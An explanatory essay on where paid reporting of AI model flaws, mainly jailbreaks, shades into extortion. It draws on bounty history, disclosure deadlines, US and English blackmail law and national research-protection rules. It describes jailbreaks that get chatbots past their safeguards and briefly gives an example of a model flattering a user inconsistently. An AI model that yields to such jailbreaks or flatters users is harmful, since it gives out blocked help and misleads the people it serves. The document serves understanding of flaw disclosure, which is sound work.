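# Telling paid disclosure of AI model flaws apart from extortion

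## How flaws in software and AI models are reported and paid for

Companies that make software and AI models (developers) learn about many of their products' flaws from outsiders. A finder is anyone who discovers a flaw and contacts the developer about it. Finders include professional researchers and ordinary users who noticed something odd. Some developers have paid for such reports since 1995, and many finders now expect money. Most of these payments are routine business. A few requests for money are extortion, and others are ambiguous enough that the developer and finder can honestly disagree about whether they are extortion.

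Take a single finding. A woman has come across a passage of text that, added to a question, gets a company's chatbot to answer things it should refuse. She could write to the company in any of four ways:

- She sends the text, her test results and the version of the model, and asks for nothing.
- She sends the same material and adds that she would be glad of a reward, if the company pays for such reports.
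- She describes what the text can do, but keeps the text itself back until the company agrees a price.
- She keeps the text back, names a price, and writes that she will publish everything on Friday if the money has not arrived.

The flaw is equally serious in all four messages, and three of them mention money. Those three differ in how they leave a company that declines to pay. If it turns down the hopeful request for a reward, it still has everything it needs for a fix. If it declines to buy the undisclosed text, it stays roughly where it was before the email came, except that it now knows a stranger holds something. If it ignores the Friday deadline, the finder herself makes its position worse. Most people would call that last message extortion, though a demand can be lawful where the person making it has a claim of right, meaning an honest and recognised entitlement to the money. The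 offer to sell is harder to judge, and it also has a practical defect. As a reader commenting on Edge's *Vulnerability disclosure policies* (2010) pointed out, no one can agree a price without knowing whether the problem is real.

### Bugs, jailbreaks and odd behaviour

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and companies deal with each other, defines a software vulnerability in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The usual cause is a programming mistake, and the company ships a patch that removes the bug for customers who install it. For AI, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "flaw", which also covers violations of safety policies and other undesirable effects of using a system. The broader term is useful because much of what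 people find in AI models would not count as a vulnerability in the older sense.

The closest equivalent to a software bug in an AI model is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a bookshop might tell its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel, and a customer might get it to name the murderer by adding certain words to the request. If the same words also get the chatbot to write rude reviews and do most of the other things the shop ruled out, the jailbreak is universal. Developers can fix a bug, but they can't rule out every jailbreak. CNAS, a Washington think tank, explains in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that training gives a model only an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Better data makes the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, so some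 jailbreaks remain possible. CNAS does not conclude that defence is hopeless. It reports that by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

A behavioural finding does not require getting past a safeguard. For example, a user can catch a model flattering her if it describes her limerick as ready for publication, but describes the same limerick as clumsy when she presents it as the work of a man she dislikes. A developer can check a bug report against what the program ought to do, but may have no written standard for checking a behavioural finding. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, a single transcript may also prove little.

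Persona reproduction is even less like a bug. Suppose a user spent months talking to a model that played a grumpy lighthouse keeper. The developer retires the model, and the user then claims to have a method for making its successor play the same character. There may be nothing wrong with the new model. There is no agreed test for whether the character is the same, and the people who care most may be those who miss him, rather than anyone responsible for security.

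### What happens to a report

A finder who sends the developer everything she knows about a flaw, without asking for anything in return, is taking part in coordinated disclosure. She tells the developer privately first, and the public learns of the flaw after a fix or at an agreed time. CERT/CC divides the work among several roles. A finder discovers the flaw, a reporter (usually the same person) passes it on, and the developer checks it and prepares the fix. Customers who run the software themselves have to install the fix. If several companies share the flaw, or if the finder and developer are in a dispute, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help.

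A developer that has prepared for flaw reports publishes a disclosure policy with rules on where to send them, what testing the developer allows, and what the finder can expect in return. This policy does not commit the developer to paying, but a bounty program does, because it is a standing offer to pay members of the public or invited people for stated kinds of flaws under stated rules.

Either document may contain a safe harbour, the developer's promise not to sue, report or ban a finder who follows the rules. In Duo's *Uprising in the Valley*, part of an oral history of bounties, Alex Rice recalled helping to write Facebook's early disclosure policy. His team worked with Marcia Hofmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and started from the idea that "It has to be safe to submit here." The promise matters because the finder has to say what she did to the product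 before she knows how the company will react.

The developer's staff, or a firm it hires, then triage the report, which means working out whether it is valid, new and serious. This is slow. Aaron Portnoy did this work from 2006 for the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from finders and passes them to the affected companies. In Duo's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, an earlier part of the oral history, he describes installing the software, tracing the cause and confirming that an attacker could use the flaw before suggesting a price, while the finder waited. For a jailbreak, the staff must also decide what counts as serious. CNAS proposes that the US government judge this by how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how long a task it keeps working through, how dangerous the released material is and how many people could repeat it.

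The finder and the developer usually keep a flaw secret for a limited period, called an embargo, while it is being repaired. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and as the embargo gets longer. An embargo also doesn't stop other people from finding the same flaw on their own. Pedram Amini, who helped found two of the early programs for buying flaws, told Duo that three researchers in different parts of the world had submitted the same bug at about the same time.

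A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids the finder to speak about the finding. An embargo gives somebody time to fix the flaw and then ends. An NDA can serve the same purpose, but it lasts as long as its terms provide, so it may still apply well after the fix or when there is no fix. Some developers saw the danger of mixing payment with secrecy early on. Chris Evans, who led security for Google's Chrome browser, said of its program that "Money wasn't used to buy silence". Google put no restrictions on publication and encouraged finders to write up their work.

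One of CERT/CC's disclosure principles is "Presume Benevolence", which advises that anyone who has taken the trouble to report a problem probably wants to reduce the risk. The principle is based on long experience rather than statistics, and mostly on experience with people who handed over what they knew. It is a good rule for reading new reports, but it is less clear how far it applies to someone who is withholding details for a price.

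### From bug secrecy to full disclosure

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure since its start in 1988, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). In its early years, it verified each report, alerted the company and published once a fix was available. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Crypto-Gram* (2001) that companies therefore had no reason to hurry, and that many flaws went unfixed for years. Some companies threatened finders who wanted to speak. During the 1990s, finders who had lost patience turned to full disclosure, publishing the details to everyone at once on mailing lists.

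In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the best-known attack on the practice. He blamed published attack instructions for a run of destructive computer worms. The worms did use the published techniques, in some cases with identical code and file names. Culp also noted that fixes had existed for as much as a year before some of the worms spread, so publication had failed to frighten users into patching.

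Schneier replied that attackers sometimes know of a flaw for months or years before the company does, and that only publicity had made companies take security seriously. The two were partly arguing about different problems. Culp's evidence concerns users who did not install fixes, while Schneier's argument concerns companies that did not write them, and it rests on his own reading of the industry rather than on measurements. They agreed that finders should tell the company first and that it was wrong to hand out ready-made attack tools. Schneier favoured giving a few weeks' notice and then publishing regardless. Publication after notice has remained normal in the field, so setting a publication date does not by itself turn a report into a threat.

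This dispute had little to do with money. People who found flaws gained reputation and sometimes customers. Schneier was tired of firms that published flaws to promote their own products, but he added that a self-interested motive does not make the information bad.

### How finders came to expect payment

Companies had offered rewards for bugs by then, but these offers were mostly curiosities. In 1983 the software company Hunter & Ready promised a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. Netscape announced the first program that resembles a modern one, the "Bugs Bounty", on 10 October 1995 for a test version of its web browser. It would pay $1,000 to the first person to report a severe security bug, provided its own staff could reproduce it. Lesser security bugs earned an item from the company store, and people who found other severe bugs entered a draw for fifty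 mugs and fifty polo shirts. A spokeswoman confirmed in an Associated Press story, The Spokesman-Review's *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, that Netscape would make the final decision on which bugs counted as severe.

Finders have complained about bounty terms for as long as bounties have existed. *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a mailing-list post signed "Alice de 'nonymous", went through Netscape's rules line by line. It calculated that the fifty prize mugs together cost Netscape about as much as one of its shares, and objected that every entry became the company's property.

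Few companies followed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for critical security bugs in 2004. Its staff argued over why people who found bugs should be paid when volunteers who wrote features were not. Lucas Adamski, then Mozilla's director of security engineering, told Duo the difference was that an underground market for bugs already existed, while nobody was buying unsolicited features. By 2004 there were also legal buyers. A firm called iDefense paid finders, reported the flaws to the companies concerned and gave its own subscribers early warning. The Zero Day Initiative began a similar business in 2005.

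These buyers changed how much finders thought a bug could be worth. At the first Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2007, Dino Dai Zovi broke into an Apple laptop for the credit and let his friend keep the machine. The next day he learned that the Zero Day Initiative would pay $10,000 for the details. Charlie Miller, who won the contest several times, once had a spare flaw in Apple's Safari browser that the rules did not let him enter. He saw nothing to gain by reporting it, so he kept it for a year, leaving Apple's users exposed, and then won again with it.

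In March 2009, Miller, Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign reading "No More Free Bugs" at a security conference in Vancouver to announce that they would stop giving their work away. Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors* reported their reasons. Miller estimated that one browser flaw shown at the conference was worth at least $50,000 on the market, compared with the contest's $5,000 prize. Dai Zovi stressed the legal danger. Companies expected finders to follow responsible disclosure rules but promised nothing in return, and some had put pressure on finders' employers. In *No more free bugs (and WOOT)* (2009), Miller urged colleagues to "stop giving away your hard work". Others, the camp named in the title of Sutton's *Hugs Not Bugs* (2009), held that finders had a moral duty to hand over flaws for free.

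"Pretty quickly, people were calling us extortionists," Dai Zovi told Duo. The label fits badly, because the campaigners announced a general refusal to work unpaid and threatened no particular company with exposure. The refusal also turned out to put little pressure on companies, since their customers could not see any harm from the campaigners' silence. Miller concluded after about nine months that it had backfired, because companies received fewer reports and issued fewer fixes, which made their software look more secure than before.

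In 2010, the French company VUPEN announced on its blog that it had found two flaws in Microsoft Office and would not give Microsoft the details without payment. This was the offer to sell from the opening example, made in public. Edge thought that finders owe nobody a report and that each report is a favour. He still considered the announcement risky, because even a vague notice may show attackers where to look, and he advised finders who want money to approach the software's maker privately or go to an established buyer.

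By then large developers had begun offering bounties themselves. Google opened its program for Chrome in 2010. Facebook followed the next year. Its team felt confident after a year of weekly professional tests, but the program had some 300 confirmed flaws by the first Monday morning. Microsoft took longer. In 2008 one of its executives had said publicly that the company would never pay for such information while he worked there, and Katie Moussouris, who eventually got its bounties started, had to work around him. Finders gained more than money from these programs. Previously, emailing a company about a flaw might have brought a lawyer's letter. A bounty makes the report solicited, as Dai Zovi told Duo, and payment implies some form of contract.

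Bounty platforms then made paid reporting available to companies that could not run their own programs. A platform such as Bugcrowd, which Casey Ellis started in 2012 according to eWeek's *Vendors Finding Value in Bug Bounty Programs* (2015), connects finders with client companies and can handle intake and triage for them. Its rival HackerOne was started partly because unpaid reporting had failed. Three of its founders had listed a hundred Silicon Valley companies and found a flaw in every one, but they struggled to get anyone to listen. By the end of 2016 Haddix, who worked for Bugcrowd and so had reason to be optimistic, counted more than 600 public programs in *The Bug Bounty Model* (2016). *Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, draws on interviews with finders and gives a gloomier picture, of gig workers who carry much of the risk. People who took up the work in those years learned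 that companies pay for flaws and that it is normal to ask about payment.

AI developers adopted this system and at first applied it mainly to ordinary software. OpenAI opened a bounty program in April 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000. Pringle, in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (2023), reported that OpenAI had accepted 14 flaws within a day or so, with an average reward of $1,287.50. The program covered flaws in areas such as logins and payments but excluded incorrect or malicious model output, and finders had to keep details confidential until OpenAI released them. Google and Microsoft opened their first AI bounties the same year. In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered invited finders up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against a safety system the company had not yet released. A jailbreak counted as universal if it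 got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions, which gave finders a fixed target, as software bounties had long done.

Outside such programs, reporting practices are less settled. People who find a flaw in a model tend to keep quiet, email one company or post about it on social media, according to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk on outside testing of AI. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for legal protection for finders, bounties for flaws and a central body to route reports. Longpre and colleagues, who compared twelve reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, found that many AI researchers did not know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. An ordinary user with a strange transcript is unlikely to know more, though she may well have heard that companies pay for bug reports.

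## When a request for payment becomes extortion

No US or English statute deals specifically with people who report flaws and ask for money. A prosecutor would have to charge the woman with the Friday deadline under general laws against threats, most of which predate the sale of software bugs. The truth of the threatened story is no defence under these laws, and the offence is complete once the demand is sent, whether or not the company pays. The finder's beliefs count for more in England than in the United States, which matters for a beginner who honestly thought this was how to claim a reward.

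### The statutes

US computer-crime law makes it a crime to send a threat across state or national borders with intent to extort money or anything else of value, if the threat is to damage a computer, to take information from one without permission, or to expose information already taken that way. This offense is in section 1030(a)(7) of GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the official edition of the federal criminal code. The section also covers demands for money over damage that the sender caused in order to make the demand, as in a ransomware attack. Prosecutors must prove both the message and the intent to extort, which are listed as separate elements in the Ninth Circuit's *15.31 Threatening to Damage a Computer*, a model instruction for juries in the western states.

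The section fits people who hold stolen data, as the hackers in the Uber case did, but it fits the woman with the jailbreak badly. She typed words into a chatbot through an account the company had given her, and she took nobody's records. "Damage" in this law means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and a chatbot still runs as before after it answers a forbidden question. A prosecutor could argue that publishing her text would help strangers impair the safeguards, but that would be a very broad reading of the definition.

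Section 875(d) fits her email much better, and it does not concern computers. In the GovInfo text, it covers anyone who, with intent to extort, sends a threat to injure "the property or reputation of the addressee or of another", or to accuse someone of a crime. The target can be a company, and the maximum sentence is two years. A promise to show publicly that a company's safeguards fail is a threat to its reputation, even if the finder discovered the failure without breaking in.

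Section 873, titled "Blackmail", is narrower. It applies to anyone who demands or receives money for not reporting a violation of federal law, and the maximum prison sentence is one year. It does not require a threat, because it also covers money taken "as a consideration for not informing". A plain jailbreak report would rarely fall under it, since a model that answers a forbidden question has not usually broken any law. The section is more likely to apply if the finder adds that, unless the company pays, she will tell a federal regulator that it lied about its safeguards. Because the section covers receiving money as well as demanding it, she may be liable even if the company suggested the bargain.

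England and Wales have a single offence, blackmail, with a much heavier maximum penalty of fourteen years. Under section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*, a person commits it by making "any unwarranted demand with menaces" to gain something or cause someone else a loss. Menaces need not involve violence. In 1937 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the word covers threats of anything detrimental or unpleasant to the person who receives them. Courts also accept that a demand may be implied, and they treat a letter as a demand once the sender posts it, according to e-lawresources' *The Law of Blackmail*. A finder therefore gains little by only hinting that the flaw will become public unless the company pays her. If the rule for letters applies to email, a second email withdrawing the demand would probably come too late.

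A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that she has reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. The test is what she actually believed, so a beginner who had read about bounties and misunderstood them might have a defence. The Court of Appeal limited this defence in *R v Harvey* (1981) by holding that nobody can believe it proper to threaten an act they know to be a crime. That limit rarely applies to a finder who threatens to publish, because publishing is usually lawful.

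### Claim of right

Section 875(d) does not define "extort", so US judges have had to work out what makes a threat wrongful. In the leading case, 22-year-old Autumn Jackson, who said she was the daughter of the comedian Bill Cosby, threatened to sell her story to The Globe, a tabloid, unless he paid her $40 million. The trial judge told the jury that it made no difference whether Cosby owed her money, and the jury convicted her.

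In *United States v. Jackson* (June 1999, available on OpenJurist), three appeal judges in New York held that instruction wrong. They gave examples of people who threaten someone's reputation for money but whom Congress could hardly have meant to imprison. The buyer of a faulty product may threaten to contact a television consumer programme if the maker will not honour its warranty. A club may threaten to post a list of members who have not paid their dues. Both have a claim of right, and the threat is connected to that claim.

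The judges explained why the connection matters by considering what happens if the person carries out the threat. If the club posts an accurate list, the members will generally pay. If the buyer complains and is right, she will probably get her refund. But once The Globe had printed Jackson's story, Cosby would have had no reason to pay her, and if he had paid beforehand, she could have come back for more. The judges treated such a threat as wrongful in itself where the person making it has no claim of right and cannot reasonably believe that she has one. A threat unconnected to a plausible claim is also wrongful, even if the target does owe the money.

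The day after the opinion in Jackson's favour came out, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that a conviction can survive a missing jury instruction if the omission made no difference. On rehearing, Judge Kearse (1999), in *U.S. v. Autumn Jackson*, upheld the convictions on that ground. According to H2O's *Note on Jackson II*, from an open legal casebook, the reasons were that no court would have awarded an adult daughter anything near $40 million and that a tabloid story would have done nothing to advance a paternity claim. A threat to sue for paternity would have been connected to such a claim.

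The same court considered the subject again when Michael Avenatti, a lawyer, appealed his conviction for extorting Nike. He represented a youth basketball coach with a grievance against the company, and Nike was willing to pay the coach $1.5 million. Without telling the coach, Avenatti had also demanded that Nike hire him to investigate its conduct, for $12 million on signing and at least $15 million in all. He threatened to hold a press conference if Nike refused. Judge Raggi (2023), in *United States v. Avenatti*, held that the demand and the threat must each connect to a claim of right. She added that someone owed a modest sum can still commit extortion by demanding far more than the claim could support.

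Avenatti argued that he was asking for a fee, so the judges looked at whether the fee was for actual work. His 2024 Supreme Court filing reproduces this part of the opinion in full. He had barely described the investigation and had proposed no hours, staff or reporting. The money would count as earned as soon as Nike paid it. The judges also tested whether he could be claiming fees for the coach's case. They imagined two lawyers working around the clock for 25 days at $1,000 an hour each, with $500,000 in expenses, and arrived at $2.9 million. (They doubled for the second lawyer twice; the correct total is $1.7 million.) They held that a jury could conclude that the demand was "a payoff for his own silence".

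A bounty gives a finder the clearest claim of right to payment. Suppose a company publishes rules promising $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a finder sends one that meets every condition, and the company refuses to pay and gives no reason. She is in much the same position as a buyer who was sold a faulty product. She can threaten to sue, or to tell other finders that the company does not honour its rules. Threatening to release the jailbreak itself is riskier, because releasing it would not help to establish the debt and would use up her leverage. A $15,000 promise also would not justify a demand for $5 million.

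Without a bounty or some other promise, a company does not normally owe anything for uninvited testing, however useful the result. A finder may have an arguable claim if the company has quietly paid several earlier finders, or if an employee has written "we'll look after you" in an email. Under *Jackson*, the jury decides whether the claim is plausible and whether the threat is connected to it. The ruling binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, though the federal appeals court in Philadelphia and the Supreme Court of New Hampshire have cited it. States also have their own extortion laws.

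### The paradox of blackmail

Publishing a true account of a jailbreak is generally lawful, and so is asking a company for money. But someone who combines the two, by threatening to publish unless the company pays, can go to prison. Legal scholars call this the paradox of blackmail. The paradox is more awkward for model flaws than for family secrets, because security professionals often approve of publishing flaws if the finder has notified the company first.

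*Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984), an influential paper by the law professor James Lindgren, argues that blackmailers bargain with other people's leverage. A man who discovers an embezzler can get money from him because the embezzler fears his employer and the police. The employer has been robbed and the police have a case to pursue, but the blackmailer, who has no dispute of his own with the embezzler, bargains away their leverage and keeps the money. In ordinary bargaining, people use their own leverage, such as a plumber's freedom to take a different job.

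In her email about the jailbreak, the woman offers the company both the details of the flaw and her silence about it. The details come from her own testing, so she can refuse to give them away for free, much as a consultant can refuse to give away a study. The pressure to pay for her silence comes from other people: customers who might leave, officials who might ask questions, and strangers who might misuse the text. If the company pays only to keep her quiet, she has sold the customers' interest in knowing, and they get nothing for it. By Lindgren's reasoning, the offer to sell the details is therefore acceptable and the Friday threat is not. Her use of an ordinary user account doesn't change this, since the leverage would belong to other people either way.

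The objection is that much lawful pressure relies on outsiders. A tenant who threatens her landlord with a bad review is using the reactions of future tenants. Lindgren can answer that the tenant, like the warranty buyer, has her own dispute to settle, and this brings his theory close to the claim of right. It is less clear how his theory applies to a finder who bought the chatbot because of its safeguards. She is one of the people with a stake in the truth, which might justify pressing for a refund of her subscription but would not justify a demand for $50,000.

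In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing what will happen if the recipient refuses a proposal with what would have happened in the normal or expected course of events. If refusal leaves the recipient worse off than that baseline, the proposal is a threat. If refusal leaves him no worse off and acceptance would make him better off, it is an offer. By this test, the proposal to sell the undisclosed jailbreak is an offer, and the Friday email is a threat, provided that the woman would otherwise have kept quiet.

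That proviso makes whether her email is a threat depend on her plans. If she had always planned to present the jailbreak at a conference on Friday, refusing to pay brings the company only what was already coming, and her paid silence looks like an offer. The company receives the same email whether or not she had that plan. Nozick recognized that "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. He imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day and proposes to skip a beating in return for some service. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how he ought to be treated. The moral baseline gives the right answer there, but it does not settle the jailbreak case, because the woman is free to publish and does not owe the company her silence.

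In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued instead that someone who buys a blackmailer's silence gains nothing from the exchange, because he is no better off than if the blackmailer had never existed. Nozick made an exception for an author who comes across damaging material while researching a book. The author may charge for leaving it out, but only as much as the omission will cost in royalties. By that reasoning, the woman could bill the company for the cost of cancelling her talk.

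She would be unwise to rely on this in court. In a 1942 case that the *Jackson* judges discussed, a man named Pignatelli demanded $500,000 to keep out of a book the statement that a relative was falsely calling himself a prince. Pignatelli offered to prove that the title was his alone. The court held this irrelevant because people must settle their claims by lawsuit or compromise and not "by using defamation as a club". The *Jackson* judges softened that rule for people with a real claim of right, but they did not make an exception for people who had meant to publish anyway. A finder in that position can avoid the problem by leaving the price out of her announcement.

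### How research protections treat payment

Several governments protect people who look for flaws in good faith, and each has had to decide how to treat those who want payment. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that contains section 1030. To qualify, a finder must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what she learns primarily to make that type of product or its users safer. The policy does not exclude people who hope for a reward, but it does exclude extortion. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* quotes the prosecutors' manual, under which searching for holes "in order to extort the owners" may be called research "but is not in good faith".

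This gives a finder little help with a borderline email, because the department did not explain in that passage where extortion begins. The policy is more useful on access. Developers commonly forbid jailbreaking in their terms of service, and the department stated that breaking such a term is not enough by itself for a federal charge. The policy concerns only the computer-crime law, so it offers no protection against a charge under section 875(d). JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out that the policy also has no effect on civil liability, so a developer can still sue.

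Belgium has a stricter rule on money. It legalised uninvited testing in 2023, subject to conditions. DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023) gives the example that a finder could not request payment for not exploiting or not disclosing a flaw. A 2024 law replaced those rules, and the official guidance under it, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB*, goes further. A finder may not "attempt to monetise the information discovered", whether by selling it to the organisation responsible or to anyone else, unless the parties explicitly agreed a reward beforehand. This rules out offering to sell the information, even without a threat. It may also rule out asking whether there is a reward, though a single sentence at the end of a complete report may not amount to an "attempt to monetise".

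The Belgian timetable leaves little room for bargaining. The finder has 24 hours to notify the organisation and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium of a possible vulnerability, and 72 hours to send both a full report with steps to reproduce it. She may not publish without the Centre's agreement. If she asks for permission and receives no refusal within 90 days, she may treat the request as granted, according to the Centre's *FAQ on the legal vulnerability reporting procedure*.

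A finder who breaks these rules loses a defence to offences such as unauthorised access, but does not necessarily commit blackmail. The Centre notes that people who commit no such offence may not need the defence, and the woman with the ordinary account may be one of them. If so, the Belgian rule against monetising would show what officials regard as good conduct, but she would not commit a crime by breaking it.

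Dutch prosecutors use their discretion under a policy on coordinated disclosure. They consider whether the finder acted in the public interest, whether she went further than necessary, and whether she could have used a less intrusive method. These criteria don't address rewards as such, but a finder who withheld details until someone paid would find it harder to argue that she had acted in the public interest.

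Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect on 3 April 2026, according to Ciberia's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) translates the new article's title as "Acts Not Considered Offenses Due to Public Interest in Cybersecurity". The conditions include immediate disclosure to the national cybersecurity centre, according to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. The finder also must not act for economic advantage, apart from the normal pay for her professional work. This condition clearly excludes a ransom and allows a salary, but it is less clear whether it allows a bounty paid to an amateur.

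### Five questions and six emails

The laws and cases suggest five questions to ask about any message that mentions both a flaw and money:

- Was the access lawful? If not, the finder may face a hacking charge even if she asks for nothing. Lawful access removes that problem but does not excuse a threat.
- Does she make the details conditional on payment? Keeping them back is not a threat in itself, but it departs from disclosure norms and leaves the flaw open while the two sides argue.
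- What will she do if the company refuses? This carries the most weight. Extortion needs a threat, and an email in which refusal has no consequences does not contain one.
- Does the money buy work or silence? A fee for a report, a test or help with the repair is payment for work. If the company already has all of that, or if nobody can describe the work, the fee is probably for silence.
- Was there a standing offer? A bounty program can give her a claim of right, up to the posted amount and on the posted conditions, which often include the developer's own ban on threats.

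The table applies these questions to six versions of the woman's email. In each version, the jailbreak is real, she found it through an ordinary account without breaking in, and the company has no bounty program unless the email mentions one. In the last column, "law" means the answer is fairly clear from statutes and cases, "norm" means it comes mainly from what the security field accepts, and "unsettled" means informed people could disagree.

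| What she writes | If the company refuses | What the money buys | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is everything I have. Do you pay for reports?" | Nothing happens | Work she has already done | Ordinary disclosure | Law and norm |
| "Here is everything. It meets your bounty rules, so please pay the posted $15,000, or I will complain publicly that you don't honour them." | She publicises the unpaid bounty and keeps the jailbreak private | Work, at the company's own price | Lawful demand under a claim of right | Law |
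| "Here is everything. I will publish in 90 days whatever you decide about a reward." | She publishes on the same day as she would have if paid | Work she has already done | Ordinary disclosure with a publication date | Norm |
| "I have a universal jailbreak. The details cost $50,000. If you don't want them, I will leave it there." | The company goes without the details | Work, which the company cannot inspect first | Probably a lawful sale, but poor practice | Unsettled |
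| "Here is everything. For $50,000 I will sign an NDA." | She does not say | Silence | Depends on whether the email implies a threat | Unsettled |
| "Pay me $50,000 by Friday or I publish everything." | She publishes because the company did not pay | Silence | Extortion | Law |

Whether the woman's offer to sell is extortion is unsettled, partly because of what she might add to it. If she writes that other buyers are interested, a jury could reasonably take this common sales remark as a threat, because those buyers may want to use the jailbreak against the company's customers. She would be safer saying that she had no plans to sell or publish it elsewhere, although she would then have less to bargain with.

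The woman's offer to sign an NDA is the most polite of the six requests and the hardest to classify. The company already has the details, so the $50,000 cannot be for those. On Lindgren's account, she is selling something that belongs to the public. A US prosecutor would still have to find a threat in the email, and she could answer that she was proposing an ordinary contract. Companies do make confidentiality a condition of payment, as OpenAI did in its 2023 bounty rules, but OpenAI was paying for a report, whereas the woman has put a separate price on her silence. An English court could look for an implied threat and would then ask whether she believed it was a proper way to press for the money.

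Her later messages can also change the result. If the company answers the 90-day email by asking for more time, and she replies that another month will cost $50,000, she is charging the company to delay publication. This puts her in a similar position to the woman with the Friday deadline, even though her first email was ordinary.

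## Publication deadlines as pressure without a price

The woman with the jailbreak puts pressure on the company even if she writes only that she will publish in 90 days. Its engineers have to set other work aside, and if they are late, customers and attackers will read about the flaw before a fix exists. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC observes that finders who see no responsible route to publication often go public "in an attempt to coerce vendors into addressing the problem", and it presents its own deadline as the more orderly alternative.

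The security field accepts the pressure of a publication deadline because the company can escape it only by repairing the product, which its customers want anyway. If the company misses the date, publication lets those customers stop using the product or watch for attacks. In Lindgren's terms, the finder uses the customers' leverage on their behalf. A company told "pay me or I publish" can escape by paying, which may leave the flaw open and the customers uninformed.

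Finders who set deadlines may also be serving their own interests. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, gives vendors 120 days and allows the security company to share the details with its own customers in the meantime. The company wants a fix or a public advisory from the vendor by the deadline, not a fee.

### How the deadlines work

CERT/CC (2000) announced on a security mailing list that it would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. The rule is still in force. CERT/CC tells vendors that the 45 days start at the first attempt to contact them, so a company gains no time by ignoring its email.

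CERT/CC will move the publication date for reasons connected with the flaw. It publishes sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It warns the vendor before publishing and includes the vendor's statement even when the two disagree. It may also decide not to publish.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows twice as long but leaves less room for negotiation. Its first message to a vendor states the deadline. The table shows how the team's *90+30 policy* and its published answers to common questions work in practice, counting from the day of the report.

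| What the vendor does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Commits to a patch by day 104 and delivers it | Day 120 |
| Has no patch coming by day 104 | Day 90 |
| Declines to fix the flaw | Straight away |
| Within 7 days, patches a flaw that attackers are already using | 30 days after the patch |
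| Has no patch coming by day 10 for a flaw that attackers are already using | Day 7 |

The extra 30 days, introduced in 2021, give users time to install the fix before the details come out. Willis (2021) listed better adoption of patches among the policy's goals. Google Project Zero (2019), last updated in July 2025, counted only 10 extensions in 2,103 cases. The longest kept Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that many companies had to work around together, private for 216 days.

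In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of each report, which company and product the report concerns and when the deadline expires, but not the technical details. Willis (2025) explained that one company often has a fix that another has yet to build into the product people use, and he hoped early notice would shorten the wait.

The trial also lets outsiders check whether the team treats its own employer leniently. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six overdue reports, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. Two had been open since 17 March. By contrast, Microsoft had recently fixed two Windows flaws in 8 and 19 days. The team evidently lists Google's overdue flaws, but listing them has not been enough to get them fixed.

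AI may be making these periods too long. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day model depends on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that the finder is probably the only person who has spotted the flaw. If attackers can turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes, withholding the details during the 30-day extension protects few of the users who have not installed the patch.

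### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

The main statistical evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that hosted a public mailing list about flaws. It used a hazard model to estimate the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if the flaw is still unpatched. Public disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times.

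*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), a conference version, estimated a similar increase of 137%. It also found that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers thought CERT/CC's contacts with vendors and the quality of its analysis might explain why vendors were slower without its involvement.

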